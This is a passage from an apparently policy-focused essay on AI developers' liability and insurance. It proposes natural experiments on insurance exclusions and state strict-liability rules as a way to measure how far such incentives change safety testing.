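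These policies can work together. A safety order can set a minimum while liability gives a developer a reason to do more, and a named executive is easier to hold responsible for either. But someone who thinks pass-through is close to zero should spend little effort arguing over how much of the company's liability an insurer may cover, and more on orders and personal penalties.

### Data that could settle the question

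As AI exclusions spread, researchers could study how insurance affects safety testing. Business policies often last a year, so a small developer whose policy renews in January may lose its cover months before a similar one whose policy renews in September. Researchers could compare how long the two test their models during those months. If the developer that lost cover starts testing longer, insurance had been weakening its incentive. If nothing changes, either liability costs weren't reaching the people who decide how much to test, or the insurer's requirements had been replacing whatever incentive its cover removed. Premium records would help to distinguish these explanations by showing whether the insurer had ever charged less for better testing.

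A similar comparison could test Weil's proposal. If one state made developers strictly liable and another didn't, researchers could check whether developers that sell mostly in the first state began to test more. The comparison would work best for small developers, because the largest ones sell everywhere. The result might not apply to a company worth $850 billion.

For the largest developers, the most useful evidence is probably in the records of release meetings, which could show who asked for a delay, what they expected it to cost, and whether anyone mentioned lawsuits, insurance or their own job. Courts may obtain some of these records in the current cases against OpenAI. Researchers would also need to know how much stock the attendees held, when they could sell it, and what happened to their careers if the model later caused harm. A developer could give an outside researcher most of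 this information in confidence, long before any court orders it to.
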